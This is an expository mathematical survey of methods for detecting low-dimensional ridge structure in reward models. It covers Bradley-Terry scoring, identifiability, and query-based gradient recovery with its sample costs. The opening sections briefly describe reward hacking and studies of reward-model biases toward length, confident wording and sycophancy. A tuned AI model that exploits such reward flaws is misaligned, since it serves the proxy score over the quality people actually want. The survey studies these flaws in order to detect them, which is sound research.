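# Methods for finding low-dimensional structure in learned reward models

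## Reward models, ridge functions and the question of how many directions matter

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers train reward models on human or synthetic judgements and then tune a language model to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In robotics and games, the input is a state or a trajectory instead of text. The input has thousands of coordinates, sometimes millions, but the score may depend on only a few combinations of them. Approximation theory and statistics both have methods for finding out whether this is true of a given function.

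### Scores from comparisons

The training data are pairs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard recipe, as Lambert (2026) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turns these choices into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

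$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds, a score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The network is usually a language model with a small linear head that maps the last hidden state (the final layer's activation vector at the final token) to the score.

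The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to the score leaves every preference probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore leave part of the score's dependence on the prompt undetermined. A method that searches for important directions in the joint space of prompts and responses can find directions that no comparison constrained.

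Unlike a reward model, a value function predicts the total future reward from a given state, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \mid s_t\big]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Lambert points out that the regression targets usually come from the current policy's own outputs and change as the policy changes. Any structure found in a value function is therefore specific to one policy at one point in training, whereas a trained reward model normally stays fixed.

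People want to know what drives either function because the score is only a proxy. Tuning reinforces whatever raises the score, and when the score rises without the quality it was meant to measure, the result is called reward hacking. The problem can start with the labels, since an annotator may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a wrong one for sounding confident, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

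Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured such biases in five open reward models, several of them near the top of the public rankings. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems and compared each incorrect answer with a concise correct answer (about 171 words on average) and a padded correct one (about 477). An older model rewarded the padding, while several newer ones penalised it, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias when curating the training data. Removing a single linear direction from the hidden state reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but not sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user.

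In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to judgements made under a written constitution also gave sycophancy a positive coefficient, although the constitution explicitly discourages it.

If a score depended on only a handful of directions, an investigator could in principle find them all, including those nobody had thought to test for. Counting known biases is a poor substitute for finding the directions, because two biases may share one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Beigi and colleagues in which length exploits and sycophancy exploits occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's representation space, and optimising a policy for one also increased the other.

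### Ridge functions and what can be identified

The precise form of "depends on only a few directions" is the ridge function. A function $f$ of $d$ inputs is a ridge function if

$$f(x) = g(Ax),$$

where $A$ is a $k \times d$ matrix and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The rows of $A$ span the ridge subspace, and $g$, a function of $k$ variables, is the profile. Statisticians know the same object as a multi-index model, and call the subspace the index space and the profile the link function. Move $x$ in any direction orthogonal to the rows of $A$ and $f$ does not change at all.

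Take a toy score with three inputs, say accuracy $x_1$, completeness $x_2$ and relevance $x_3$:

$$f(x) = (x_1 + x_2)\,x_3.$$

Here $d = 3$ and $k = 2$. The rows are $a_1 = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $a_2 = (0,0,1)$. In the coordinates $u = a_1 \cdot x$ and $v = a_2 \cdot x$, the profile is $g(u,v) = \sqrt{2}\,uv$. The score is constant along $(1,-1,0)$, so trading accuracy for completeness one for one doesn't change it.

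Rotating the two rows by 45 degrees within their plane gives $b_1 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$ and $b_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$. With $s = b_1 \cdot x$ and $t = b_2 \cdot x$, the same function becomes $f(x) = (s^2 - t^2)/\sqrt{2}$. The original form was a product of two quantities a person could name, but $s$ and $t$ are mixtures of those quantities and have no obvious meaning. The two forms agree at every input, so no amount of data on $f$ can distinguish them.

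The general argument takes one line. For any $k \times k$ orthogonal matrix $Q$,

$$g(Ax) = g(Q^\top Q A x) = \tilde g(\tilde A x), \qquad \tilde A = QA, \quad \tilde g(y) = g(Q^\top y),$$

so the profile absorbs the rotation. Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010), in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, prove that this is the only freedom left. If two matrices with orthonormal rows both represent $f$, and $f$ genuinely varies in all $k$ directions, then the matrices differ by an orthogonal matrix. For $k = 1$ that leaves only the sign of the direction. For $k \ge 2$ the subspace is identifiable and the individual rows are not, so a recovered basis vector need not correspond to "length" or "politeness" or any other meaningful feature. Picking out particular vectors inside the subspace takes a further assumption about $g$.

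The form $g(Ax)$ does not by itself determine $k$. Every function has this form with $k = d$, and a function with a two-dimensional ridge subspace also has it with $k = 3$. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, therefore define the model by the smallest rank that works.

A trained network will hardly ever be an exact ridge function, so in practice the question is how well one approximates it. That requires a reference distribution $\rho$, which fixes the inputs over which the error is averaged. For a given subspace the best profile in mean squared error is the conditional average

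$$\mu(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[f(x) \mid Ax = y\big],$$

that is, the mean of $f$ over all inputs with the same $k$ coordinates. Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016), in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation*, show that this approximation, and hence its error, depends on the subspace and not on the basis chosen for it. Rotation ambiguity therefore does no harm to prediction. It only harms interpretation.

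Some simple functions have no ridge structure. Constantine and colleagues give the example $f(x) = \|x\|^2$, which changes equally in every direction. It depends on just one number, the length of $x$, but that number is not a linear combination of the inputs.

### Why assume structure at all

Without an assumption of this kind, approximating a function of many variables is infeasible in the worst case, even if the function is very smooth. Consider the infinitely differentiable functions on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ whose values and partial derivatives of every order stay between $-1$ and $1$. According to Fornasier and colleagues, Novak and Woźniakowski proved that approximating every such function uniformly to any error below 1 takes at least $2^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ samples. With fewer samples, no method can guarantee a smaller error than 1, which is already guaranteed by approximating every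 function by zero. For $d = 100$, the bound is about $10^{15}$ samples. For a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, a common width in language models with seven or eight billion parameters, the bound has 617 digits.

This is the curse of dimensionality. It concerns the hardest function in the class, and a particular reward model may be far easier. But no method is guaranteed to succeed if smoothness is the only assumption.

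If $f$ is a ridge function and the subspace is known, the problem shrinks to $k$ dimensions. For $k = 3$, a grid with ten points per axis needs 1,000 evaluations, regardless of $d$. Finding the subspace is the hard part, and ridge structure alone does not guarantee that a few queries will be enough. Fornasier and colleagues construct a function on the unit sphere that is zero except on the cap where $a \cdot x > 1/2$, for some unknown unit vector $a$, and rises to 1 at $a$. In high dimension, the cap covers an exponentially small share of the sphere, and exponentially many such caps fit without overlapping. If every query returns zero, it therefore takes exponentially many queries to rule out such a function and conclude that $f$ is zero everywhere. A reward model that reacts only to one rare pattern would present the same difficulty. The positive theorems therefore require $f$ to vary appreciably,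 on average, along every direction of its ridge subspace.

In some fields, ridge structure can be proved. *Many physical laws are ridge functions* (2016) derives it from dimensional analysis, which requires the units in a physical law to balance. No comparable proof is available for a network trained on preferences, so ridge structure there is a hypothesis to test.

### Four things called "low-dimensional"

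Much of the confusion in this area arises because "low-dimensional" has four meanings. So far it has meant that the score is insensitive to movement off a small subspace. People also call a model low-dimensional when its hidden states mostly vary within a small subspace, when fine-tuning changes its weights by a matrix of low rank, or when preferences differ little from person to person. None of these last three properties implies that the score has a small ridge subspace.

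High variance in the hidden states along a direction is easy to mistake for sensitivity of the score to that direction. Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, $h_1$ with variance 99 and $h_2$ with variance 1, and the score is $h_2$. Then $h_1$ accounts for 99% of the variance but has no effect on the score.

Real language models can behave this way. Quemy (2026) found in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final hidden state of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but almost none of what the model needs to predict the next token. Moving the state along the eight highest-variance directions shifted the output distribution by 0.12 nats (a unit of divergence between distributions). Moves of the same size shifted it by 0.56 nats along eight random directions and by 6.0 nats along eight directions chosen for their effect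 on the output. Across six models, staying within 5% of normal prediction quality required 70 to 90% of the available width. Salfati (2026) reports a similar result in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a study from a compression company. Keeping the eight top-variance directions in the middle blocks of GPT-2 preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441.

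A low count of varying directions also needs to be checked against the sample size. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an effective rank of 57 to 63 for the 4,096-coordinate hidden states of a Llama model. The measurement used 200 prompts, so if each prompt contributed one vector, the rank could not have exceeded 200 for any model.

These results concern next-token prediction. A reward model outputs a single number, which may well require fewer dimensions. Quemy found that GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token, also a single number, could be estimated from six fitted coordinates at a middle layer, while the full predictive distribution needed hundreds. The six coordinates explained only 72% of the variance in that uncertainty, and the fit used a nonlinear chart instead of a ridge function. Still, the result suggests that the number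 of dimensions needed depends on what one is trying to predict from the hidden state.

A low-rank weight update describes the difference between two networks. If training replaces a weight matrix $W$ by $W + UV^\top$ with $U$ and $V$ thin, the output can still depend on every input coordinate through $W$. Quemy makes the same distinction, noting that the low dimension earlier work found in fine-tuning coexists with the high dimension of the state that the finished model uses.

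How reward functions vary between people is a separate question from how many directions matter within each function. The plain Bradley-Terry model assumes one score for everybody and no annotator effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption among those often violated in practice. One remedy, used in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), is to fit a separate reward function for each user. Suppose these functions were all weighted sums of three shared ones, $r_u = c_{u1}\phi_1 + c_{u2}\phi_2 + c_{u3}\phi_3$. Three numbers would then describe each person's reward function, but each $\phi_j$ could still depend on every coordinate of the response.

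### Which input space, and what access

Whether a score has a small ridge subspace also depends on which representation is treated as the input. The function $\|x\|^2$ has no ridge structure in the coordinates $x_i$, but in the coordinates $x_i^2$ it is a sum, so $k = 1$. Invertible linear changes of coordinates preserve $k$, but nonlinear changes, like those applied by every layer of a deep network, can alter it completely.

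Text has no directions to move in because tokens are discrete, and no word is one hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". An investigator therefore has to choose a continuous representation. The closest to the text is the sequence of token embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each token. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, a 500-token response has about two million coordinates, and almost every point in that space corresponds to no text.

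Hidden states are smaller, but the problem differs at each layer. At the last layer, the linear head makes the score a ridge function of the hidden state with $k = 1$, but this doesn't explain how the network computed that state.

People can interpret hand-made features such as the character and paragraph counts in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), but these features don't fully determine a network's score. Two responses with equal counts can get different scores, and the features can't account for the difference.

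Access to the model further limits the choice of method. Someone with the weights can inspect the head, intervene on hidden states and compute gradients, and one backward pass gives all $d$ partial derivatives at a point. Someone who can only query the function, but at any vector, can estimate the same gradient by finite differences with $d + 1$ evaluations, or 4,097 for a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates. Fornasier and colleagues assume queries at freely chosen points of a ball in $\mathbb{R}^d$, which for a language reward model means feeding the network vectors in place of words. A commercial interface that accepts only text doesn't allow the small steps that finite differences need. Someone with only a log of past responses and their scores is in the setting of Bruna and Hsu, where the data arrive at random and the investigator can't choose the inputs.

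## Finding ridge directions by querying a function

Suppose an investigator can evaluate a function at any vector but knows nothing of its internals. If the function has the form $f(x) = g(a \cdot x)$, with an unknown unit vector $a$ and an unknown profile $g$, its gradient lies along the same line everywhere. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(x) = g'(a \cdot x)\, a,$$

so only the length and the sign of the gradient change from point to point. One accurate gradient, at a point where the profile has a non-zero slope, gives the ridge direction up to sign. Finite differences along the coordinate axes supply that gradient for $d+1$ queries. Fornasier and colleagues need far fewer when most entries of $a$ are close to zero.

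### Recovering one direction

Take a base point $\xi$, a probing direction $\varphi$ and a small step $\varepsilon$. Taylor's theorem gives

$$\frac{f(\xi + \varepsilon\varphi) - f(\xi)}{\varepsilon} = g'(a\cdot\xi)\,(a\cdot\varphi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\, g''(a\cdot\zeta)\,(a\cdot\varphi)^2$$

for some point $\zeta$ between the two queries. Two queries therefore measure the inner product of the gradient with $\varphi$, up to an error that shrinks with $\varepsilon$. With $m$ probing directions at the same base point, the investigator has $m$ linear equations for the $d$ entries of the gradient.

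If $m$ is smaller than $d$, infinitely many vectors satisfy the equations. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few linear measurements, uses the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm). This favours sparse vectors. For example, the solutions of $z_1 + 2z_2 = 2$ include $(0, 1)$, with absolute sum 1, and $(0.4, 0.8)$, with absolute sum 1.2. Minimising the $\ell_1$ norm gives $(0, 1)$, which has a zero entry, while least squares gives $(0.4, 0.8)$, the solution with the smallest Euclidean length.

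Algorithm 1 of Fornasier and colleagues puts these pieces together:

1. Draw $n$ base points $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ uniformly from the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$.
2. Draw $m$ probing directions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$. Each entry is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ with equal probability, and the same $m$ directions serve at every base point.
3. Query $f$ at every $\xi_j$ and every $\xi_j + \varepsilon\varphi_i$, and compute the difference quotients $y_{ij}$.
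4. For each base point, find the vector $\hat x_j$ with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm among all $z$ that satisfy $\varphi_i \cdot z = y_{ij}$ for every $i$.
5. Keep the longest of the $n$ estimated gradients and scale it to unit length. This is $\hat a$.
6. Set $\hat g(t) = f(t\hat a)$ and $\hat f(x) = \hat g(\hat a \cdot x)$.

A random-sign probe combines all the coordinates, so every large entry of $a$ affects every measurement. A probe along a single axis measures only one entry of the gradient, so if $a$ has ten large entries among thousands, most axis probes return values near zero.

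Step 5 keeps only the longest gradient estimate, because its direction has the best error guarantee. Every estimate is within the same distance $\nu$ of the true gradient at its base point. Scaling an estimate to unit length therefore gives a direction whose error is at most $2\nu$ divided by the estimate's original length. A plain average of the estimates could fail, since the profile may rise at some base points and fall at others, and the gradients would then cancel.

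Step 6 estimates the profile $g$ by querying $f(t\hat a)$ at evenly spaced values of $t$. A hundred values take a hundred queries, whatever $d$ is, and ordinary one-variable interpolation estimates $g$ between them. If $\hat a$ is slightly wrong, then $f(t\hat a) = g(t\, a\cdot\hat a)$, which is the true profile stretched slightly along the $t$-axis.

### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The theorem concerns functions on a ball slightly larger than the unit ball, since some probes leave the sphere. Three constants describe the function. $C_1$ limits how far the direction spreads over the coordinates: for some $q$ with $0 < q \le 1$,

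$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |a_i|^q\Big)^{1/q} \le C_1.$$

$C_2$ is an upper bound on the absolute values of $g$, $g'$ and $g''$. The third constant is the mean squared slope of the profile over the sphere,

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,g'(a\cdot x)^2\,\big], \qquad x \text{ uniform on the unit sphere}.$$

Let $m$ lie between $\log d$ and $d/(\log 6)^2$, which is about $0.31\,d$. Then for any $s$ between 0 and 1, Algorithm 1 uses $n(m+1)$ queries to find the direction and returns a function $\hat f$ with

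$$\max_x |f(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\le\; 2C_2(1+\bar\varepsilon)\,\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-s)} - \nu}, \qquad \nu = C'\left(\Big[\frac{m}{\log(d/m)}\Big]^{\frac12-\frac1q} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-cm} - e^{-\sqrt{md}} - 2\exp\!\big(-2ns^2\alpha^2/C_2^4\big).$$

The first term of $\nu$ comes from the entries of $a$ that are small but not zero, which $\ell_1$ minimisation cannot recover exactly. This term falls roughly as $m^{-1/2}$ for $q = 1$ and as $m^{-3/2}$ for $q = 1/2$, so a sparser direction needs fewer probes. The second term is the finite-difference error.

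The quantity $\sqrt{\alpha(1-s)}$ is a lower bound on the steepest slope found among the base points, and the guarantee is vacuous unless $\nu$ is smaller than this bound. The algorithm does not use $s$. A larger $s$ lowers the bound and makes it more likely that some base point reaches it. The length of the probing steps is $\bar\varepsilon = \varepsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, which is $0.32$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $m = 400$ and $d = 4{,}096$.

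The first two failure terms cover an unlucky draw of probing directions. The last term covers base points that all land where the profile is flatter than average. For $g(y) = \sin y$, the last term is negligible because $C_2 = 1$ and $\alpha$ is close to 1. With 50 base points and $s = 1/2$, it is about $2e^{-25}$, or 3 in 100 billion.

The theorem doesn't give values for $c$ and $C'$ ($C'$ depends only on $C_1$ and $C_2$), so it provides rates but no guarantee that 400 probes are enough for a particular function. Comparing $\hat f$ with $f$ at new inputs is a more direct check, but it covers only the region where those inputs fall.

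### The price for a hidden state

For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates and 50 base points, the full finite-difference method requires $50 \times 4{,}097 = 204{,}850$ queries. With 400 probes per base point, Algorithm 1 requires $50 \times 401 = 20{,}050$, about a tenth as many.

That saving requires the direction $a$ to be nearly sparse in the given coordinates. For $q = 1$, the sum of the absolute entries of $a$ measures this sparsity. The sum is 1 if $a$ points along a single coordinate, 64 if all 4,096 entries have the same size, and about 51 for a typical random direction. In the proof, the first part of the gradient error is a numerical constant times $C_1C_2\,[m/\log(d/m)]^{-1/2}$, where the last factor is about 0.076 for 400 probes. For a typical random direction, $C_1$ is about 51, so the product is about $3.9\,C_2$ before multiplying by the constant. Since the gradient is never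 longer than $C_2$, the bound then allows an error larger than the gradient.

Nothing in the form of a reward model requires the head direction to be sparse in the coordinates of the hidden state. Suppose a developer rotated the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and rotated the weights $w_r$ of the linear head to match. Every text would keep its score, because $(Qw_r)\cdot(Qh) = w_r\cdot h$, but a sparse head direction would in general become dense. Sparsity therefore depends on how a particular network lays out its coordinates, and cannot be inferred from the scores alone. It is more plausible inside a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, because such a function gives individual coordinates a role that rotation would destroy. The numerical test in Fornasier and colleagues used a function that depended on exactly two of its 1,000 inputs, so it doesn't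 show whether directions in a hidden state are sparse.

An investigator could measure the sparsity with one full finite-difference gradient, which takes 4,097 queries. But if $f$ is an exact ridge function with one direction, that gradient already gives the direction. Algorithm 1 is useful when the investigator already has reason to expect a sparse direction or needs gradients at many points.

Finite differences also require precise values of $f$, because dividing by a small $\varepsilon$ multiplies any noise by $1/\varepsilon$. In the test with 1,000 inputs, Fornasier and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 to a function whose largest value is 1. They set $\varepsilon = 0.1$, used between 6 and 60 base points with 20 to 200 probes each, and ran every combination 100 times. Recovery improved steadily as the noise fell, and at 0.001 the success rates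 were almost the same as without noise.

Rounding error affects the scores even when the network is deterministic. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a score between 2 and 4 can change only in increments of $1/64$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 400 probes and a slope of 1, a typical probe changes the score by $0.1 \times 1/20 = 0.005$, which rounding would usually erase. The queries would need a 32-bit format or a larger $\varepsilon$.

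### Several directions

A function with $k$ ridge directions has the form $f(x) = g(Ax)$, and its gradient is $\nabla f(x) = A^\top \nabla g(Ax)$. Each gradient is a weighted combination of the $k$ rows of $A$, with weights that depend on $x$, so one gradient is not enough to recover the whole ridge subspace.

Algorithm 2 keeps the first four steps, then makes the estimated gradients the columns of a $d \times n$ matrix $\hat X$. It computes the singular value decomposition of $\hat X$, which yields orthogonal directions ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for, and uses the top $k$ as the rows of $\hat A$. It again estimates the profile by querying $f$ directly, with $\hat g(y) = f(\hat A^\top y)$, now on a grid in $k$ dimensions.

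The toy score $(x_1 + x_2)\,x_3$ has gradient $(x_3,\, x_3,\, x_1 + x_2)$. The gradient is $(0.8, 0.8, 0.6)$ at both $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, so two base points can still leave the matrix with rank 1. A third base point, $(0, 0.6, -0.8)$, has gradient $(-0.8, -0.8, 0.6)$, and the gradients then span the plane through $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The gradient at any other base point also lies in that plane.

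If $f$ has exactly $k$ ridge directions, any collection of its gradients has rank at most $k$, so finding $k+1$ linearly independent gradients refutes that hypothesis. Algorithm 2 takes $k$ as given. In practice, an investigator would choose $k$ by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values, since the later ones will be small but not exactly zero when the gradients are estimated.

Theorem 4.1 gives a guarantee of the same shape as before. The error bound gains a factor $\sqrt k$, the two parts of the gradient error gain factors $k^{1/q}$ and $k^2$, and $\alpha$ changes its meaning. It is now the $k$-th largest eigenvalue of the matrix

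$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big], \qquad x \text{ uniform on the unit sphere},$$

which is the mean squared slope along the weakest of the $k$ directions. The number of base points that the theorem requires grows like $k\log k/\alpha$, so the weakest direction sets the price. If a score depended strongly on length and faintly on politeness, an investigator who wanted both would need enough base points to detect the faint one.

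The singular vectors also have the rotation ambiguity. If $f$ is a sum of more ridge functions than the input space has dimensions, the gradients can span the whole space, and this kind of decomposition can't separate the terms.

### Doing without sparsity

*Capturing ridge functions in high dimensions from point queries* (Cohen, Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues, 2012) presents an earlier method that finds the profile before the direction. It works on the cube $[0,1]^d$ and assumes that the entries of $a$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Then $a \cdot x$ equals $t$ at any point $(t, t, \dots, t)$ on the cube's diagonal, whatever $a$ is, so queries along the diagonal trace out the profile. The algorithm searches the diagonal for a stretch where the profile changes, then queries points around it to find $a$.

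Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral (2013), in *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions*, report that from $d$ queries onwards the method's worst-case error falls as fast as for a function of one variable. They also show how much the method depends on having the whole cube as its domain. If the inputs are restricted to the part of the cube inside the unit ball, the diagonal stops at a distance of 1 from the origin, and the queries cover the profile only up to $\|a\|_1/\sqrt d$. If $a$ is a single coordinate axis in 4,096 dimensions, they cover the first 64th of its range. A function on the smaller domain is harder to recover because the most informative queries are no longer available. For a reward model, the assumption of non-negative weights might suit hand-made features that each make a response better, but a direction in a hidden state will normally have entries of both signs.

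*Learning Non-Parametric Basis Independent Models from Point Queries via Low-Rank Methods* (Tyagi and Cevher, 2013) drops both the sign condition and the sparsity assumption. It uses the fact that the $d \times n$ matrix of gradients has low rank $k$, and so has only $k(d + n - k)$ free parameters instead of $dn$. Each measurement adds up finite differences from all $n$ base points, with a separate random direction at each. A convex program then looks for the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values among those that agree with the measurements. Minimizing this sum favors low rank, just as minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm favors sparsity.

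For one direction whose profile has a non-zero slope at the origin, the number of queries is of order $\log d$ with sparsity and order $d$ without it. Both figures leave out constants, which matter at realistic sizes. With $d = 4{,}096$, $n = 50$ and $k = 1$, the gradient matrix has 4,145 free parameters. Taking one measurement per parameter, at 50 probes each, and adding the base points requires $50 \times 4{,}146 = 207{,}300$ queries. Full finite differences at the same base points measure every entry of the matrix directly and require slightly fewer, 204,850. The gap widens as $k$ grows. Tyagi and Cevher therefore contribute a guarantee for arbitrary directions with a query count polynomial in $d$, rather than a way to use fewer queries.

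Noise is a problem here too. If each query has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each summed measurement has noise of variance $2n\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the theory requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink at least as fast as $\sqrt\alpha/d$. Tyagi and Cevher conclude that their scheme is sensitive to noise unless $\sigma$ falls as the dimension grows or the investigator makes many more queries. They note that an oracle that returns gradients would be ideal.

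Anyone with a network's weights can compute its gradients by backpropagation, so 50 base points take 50 backward passes. This does not require probing directions, a choice of $\varepsilon$ or an assumption of sparsity. The only remaining step of Algorithm 2 is the singular value decomposition of the gradients, which is equivalent to averaging their outer products over the base points and computing eigenvectors. Query methods are therefore mainly useful for models whose weights are unavailable, and only if the interface accepts vectors.

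An investigator who has only a log of past inputs and scores cannot choose where to query the function. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2017) studies statistical methods for this case. Sliced inverse regression, one such method, sorts the data by output, cuts the sorted list into slices and averages the inputs within each slice. If the inputs follow an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, and have been standardised, the slice averages vary only within the ridge subspace. With $N$ data points, the error falls like $N^{-1/2}$.

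The method can miss directions. For $f(x) = (a\cdot x)^2$ and a distribution symmetric about zero, $x$ and $-x$ always fall in the same slice, so every slice average is zero in expectation and the method cannot detect $a$. A related method that compares the spread of the inputs within slices can detect it. Glaws and colleagues show that both methods can also suggest a small subspace for functions that are not ridge functions, which would lead a user to discard directions that matter.

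### When the profile is flat

Gradients identify the direction $a$ only where the profile $g$ has nonzero slope, and at almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere, $a \cdot x$ is close to zero. If $x$ is uniform on the unit sphere, $a \cdot x$ has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is $1/64$, so $a \cdot x$ is typically within a few hundredths of zero. As $d$ grows, $\alpha$ comes to depend almost entirely on how $g$ behaves near zero.

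The cube $g(y) = y^3$ has slope $3y^2$, which is 3 at the end of its range and 0 at the origin. Since the mean of $(a\cdot x)^4$ over the sphere is $3/(d(d+2))$,

$$\alpha = 9\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a \cdot x)^4\big] = \frac{27}{d(d+2)},$$

which is $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ at $d = 4{,}096$. The root-mean-square slope is about 0.0013, so estimated gradients must be accurate to better than roughly a thousandth before they say anything about $a$.

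Small gradients increase the number of base points that Theorem 3.1 requires. For the cube, $C_2$ is about 6, and with $s = 1/2$ the last failure term drops to 10% only at around $3 \times 10^{15}$ base points. Much of this number comes from slack in the proof, since the corresponding term of Theorem 4.1, applied with $k = 1$, requires about 400 million. In exact arithmetic, one base point would be enough, because a tiny gradient's direction is as well defined as a large one's. The practical obstacle is that rounding error and noise do not shrink with the slope.

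In general, if the first $M$ derivatives of $g$ vanish at the origin and the next does not, $\alpha$ falls like $d^{-M}$. For $g(y) = y^2$, where $M = 1$, $\alpha$ is $4/d$, or about 0.001 at $d = 4{,}096$. Tyagi and Cevher extend this case to several directions, where $\alpha$ is of order $1/d$ if the gradient of $g$ vanishes at the origin but the matrix of second derivatives has full rank and varies smoothly. The query count remains polynomial in $d$, but for one direction without sparsity it is of order $d^{2M}$. For $g(y) = y^3$, where $M = 2$, that is $d^4$, or $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ at $d = 4{,}096$.

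Fornasier and colleagues suggest using a sphere of larger radius so that the base points cover more of the profile. On a sphere of radius 64 in 4,096 dimensions, $a \cdot x$ has standard deviation 1 and the mean squared slope of the cube rises to about 27. This helps against rounding error, but it doesn't reduce the number of base points in the theorem, which depends on $\alpha$ only through the ratio $\alpha/C_2^2$. The cube also reaches larger values and steeper slopes on the larger ball, and after rescaling to the unit ball the ratio is unchanged.

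For some profiles, $\alpha$ shrinks faster than any power of $d$. The spherical-cap function described earlier has the profile $g(y) = 8(y - \tfrac12)^3$ for $y > \tfrac12$ and zero below. This profile is twice continuously differentiable, so smoothness doesn't exclude it. In 4,096 dimensions the cap covers less than one part in $10^{257}$ of the sphere, so in practice the function's value and gradient would be zero at every base point drawn. Access to the weights would not help an investigator who used them only to compute gradients at sampled points.

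A trained network could combine both kinds of term, for example in the score $g_1(a_1\cdot x) + g_2(a_2\cdot x)$, where $g_1$ has a steady slope and $g_2$ is the cap profile. Algorithm 1 would recover $a_1$, and the fit would pass any test on randomly drawn inputs. But the data would contain no evidence of $a_2$, and missing it would matter in practice once an optimiser searched for inputs with high scores.

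### Simple functions that are hard to sample

Mayer and colleagues show that a cleverer choice of queries cannot overcome the flatness problem, so it is not just a weakness of gradient methods. They consider all ridge functions $f(x) = g(a \cdot x)$ on the unit ball in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $a$ is any vector of length at most 1 and $g$ has smoothness $r$, which means roughly $r$ bounded derivatives. They ask how large this class is and how many queries it takes to identify one of its members.

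They measure the size of the class by how well a finite list of functions can approximate it. Let $e_k$ be the smallest error with which a list of $2^{k-1}$ functions can approximate every member, so that $k-1$ bits are enough to specify a function to within $e_k$. For smooth profiles of one variable, $e_k$ falls like $k^{-r}$. For the ridge class it falls at the same rate once $k$ exceeds a constant times $d \log d$, where $d \log d$ is about 34,000 at $d = 4{,}096$, so by this measure a ridge function is hardly more complicated than its profile. The proof lists finitely many directions and finitely many profiles and pairs each direction with each profile. For general functions of $d$ variables with the same smoothness, the error falls no faster than $k^{-r/d}$ up to a constant, which is very slow when $d$ is large.

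Querying function values is nevertheless a very inefficient way to identify a ridge function. When a deterministic algorithm runs on the zero function, it queries a fixed list of points, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. If the list has at most $2^{d-1}$ points, there is a direction $a$ far enough from all of them that a ridge function $f$ can be zero at every point on the list and still rise near $a$. The algorithm receives only zeros from both $f$ and $-f$, so it returns the same approximation for both, and its error on at least one of them is no smaller than the largest value of $f$. For any finite smoothness $r$, the worst-case error therefore stays above a fixed constant until the number of queries exceeds $2^{d-1}$, which has 1,233 digits at $d = 4{,}096$. In this setting, the ridge assumption brings almost no benefit over smoothness alone.

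When $r > 1$, the problem disappears if the profile also satisfies $|g'(0)| \ge \kappa$ for some fixed $\kappa > 0$. Finite differences from the origin along each coordinate axis then recover the direction with $d+1$ queries, and the remaining queries can be used to estimate the profile. After $N$ queries in total, the worst-case error is at most a constant times $(N-d)^{-r}$, which is nearly the rate for a function of one variable.

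Without sparsity, the number of queries must be at least of order $d$. With fewer than $d$ queries, some nonzero direction $a$ is orthogonal to every query point, so $f(x) = a\cdot x$ and $-f$ are both zero at all of them and the queries can't distinguish the two functions. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates therefore requires about 4,100 queries, compared with $2^{4095}$ without the slope condition.

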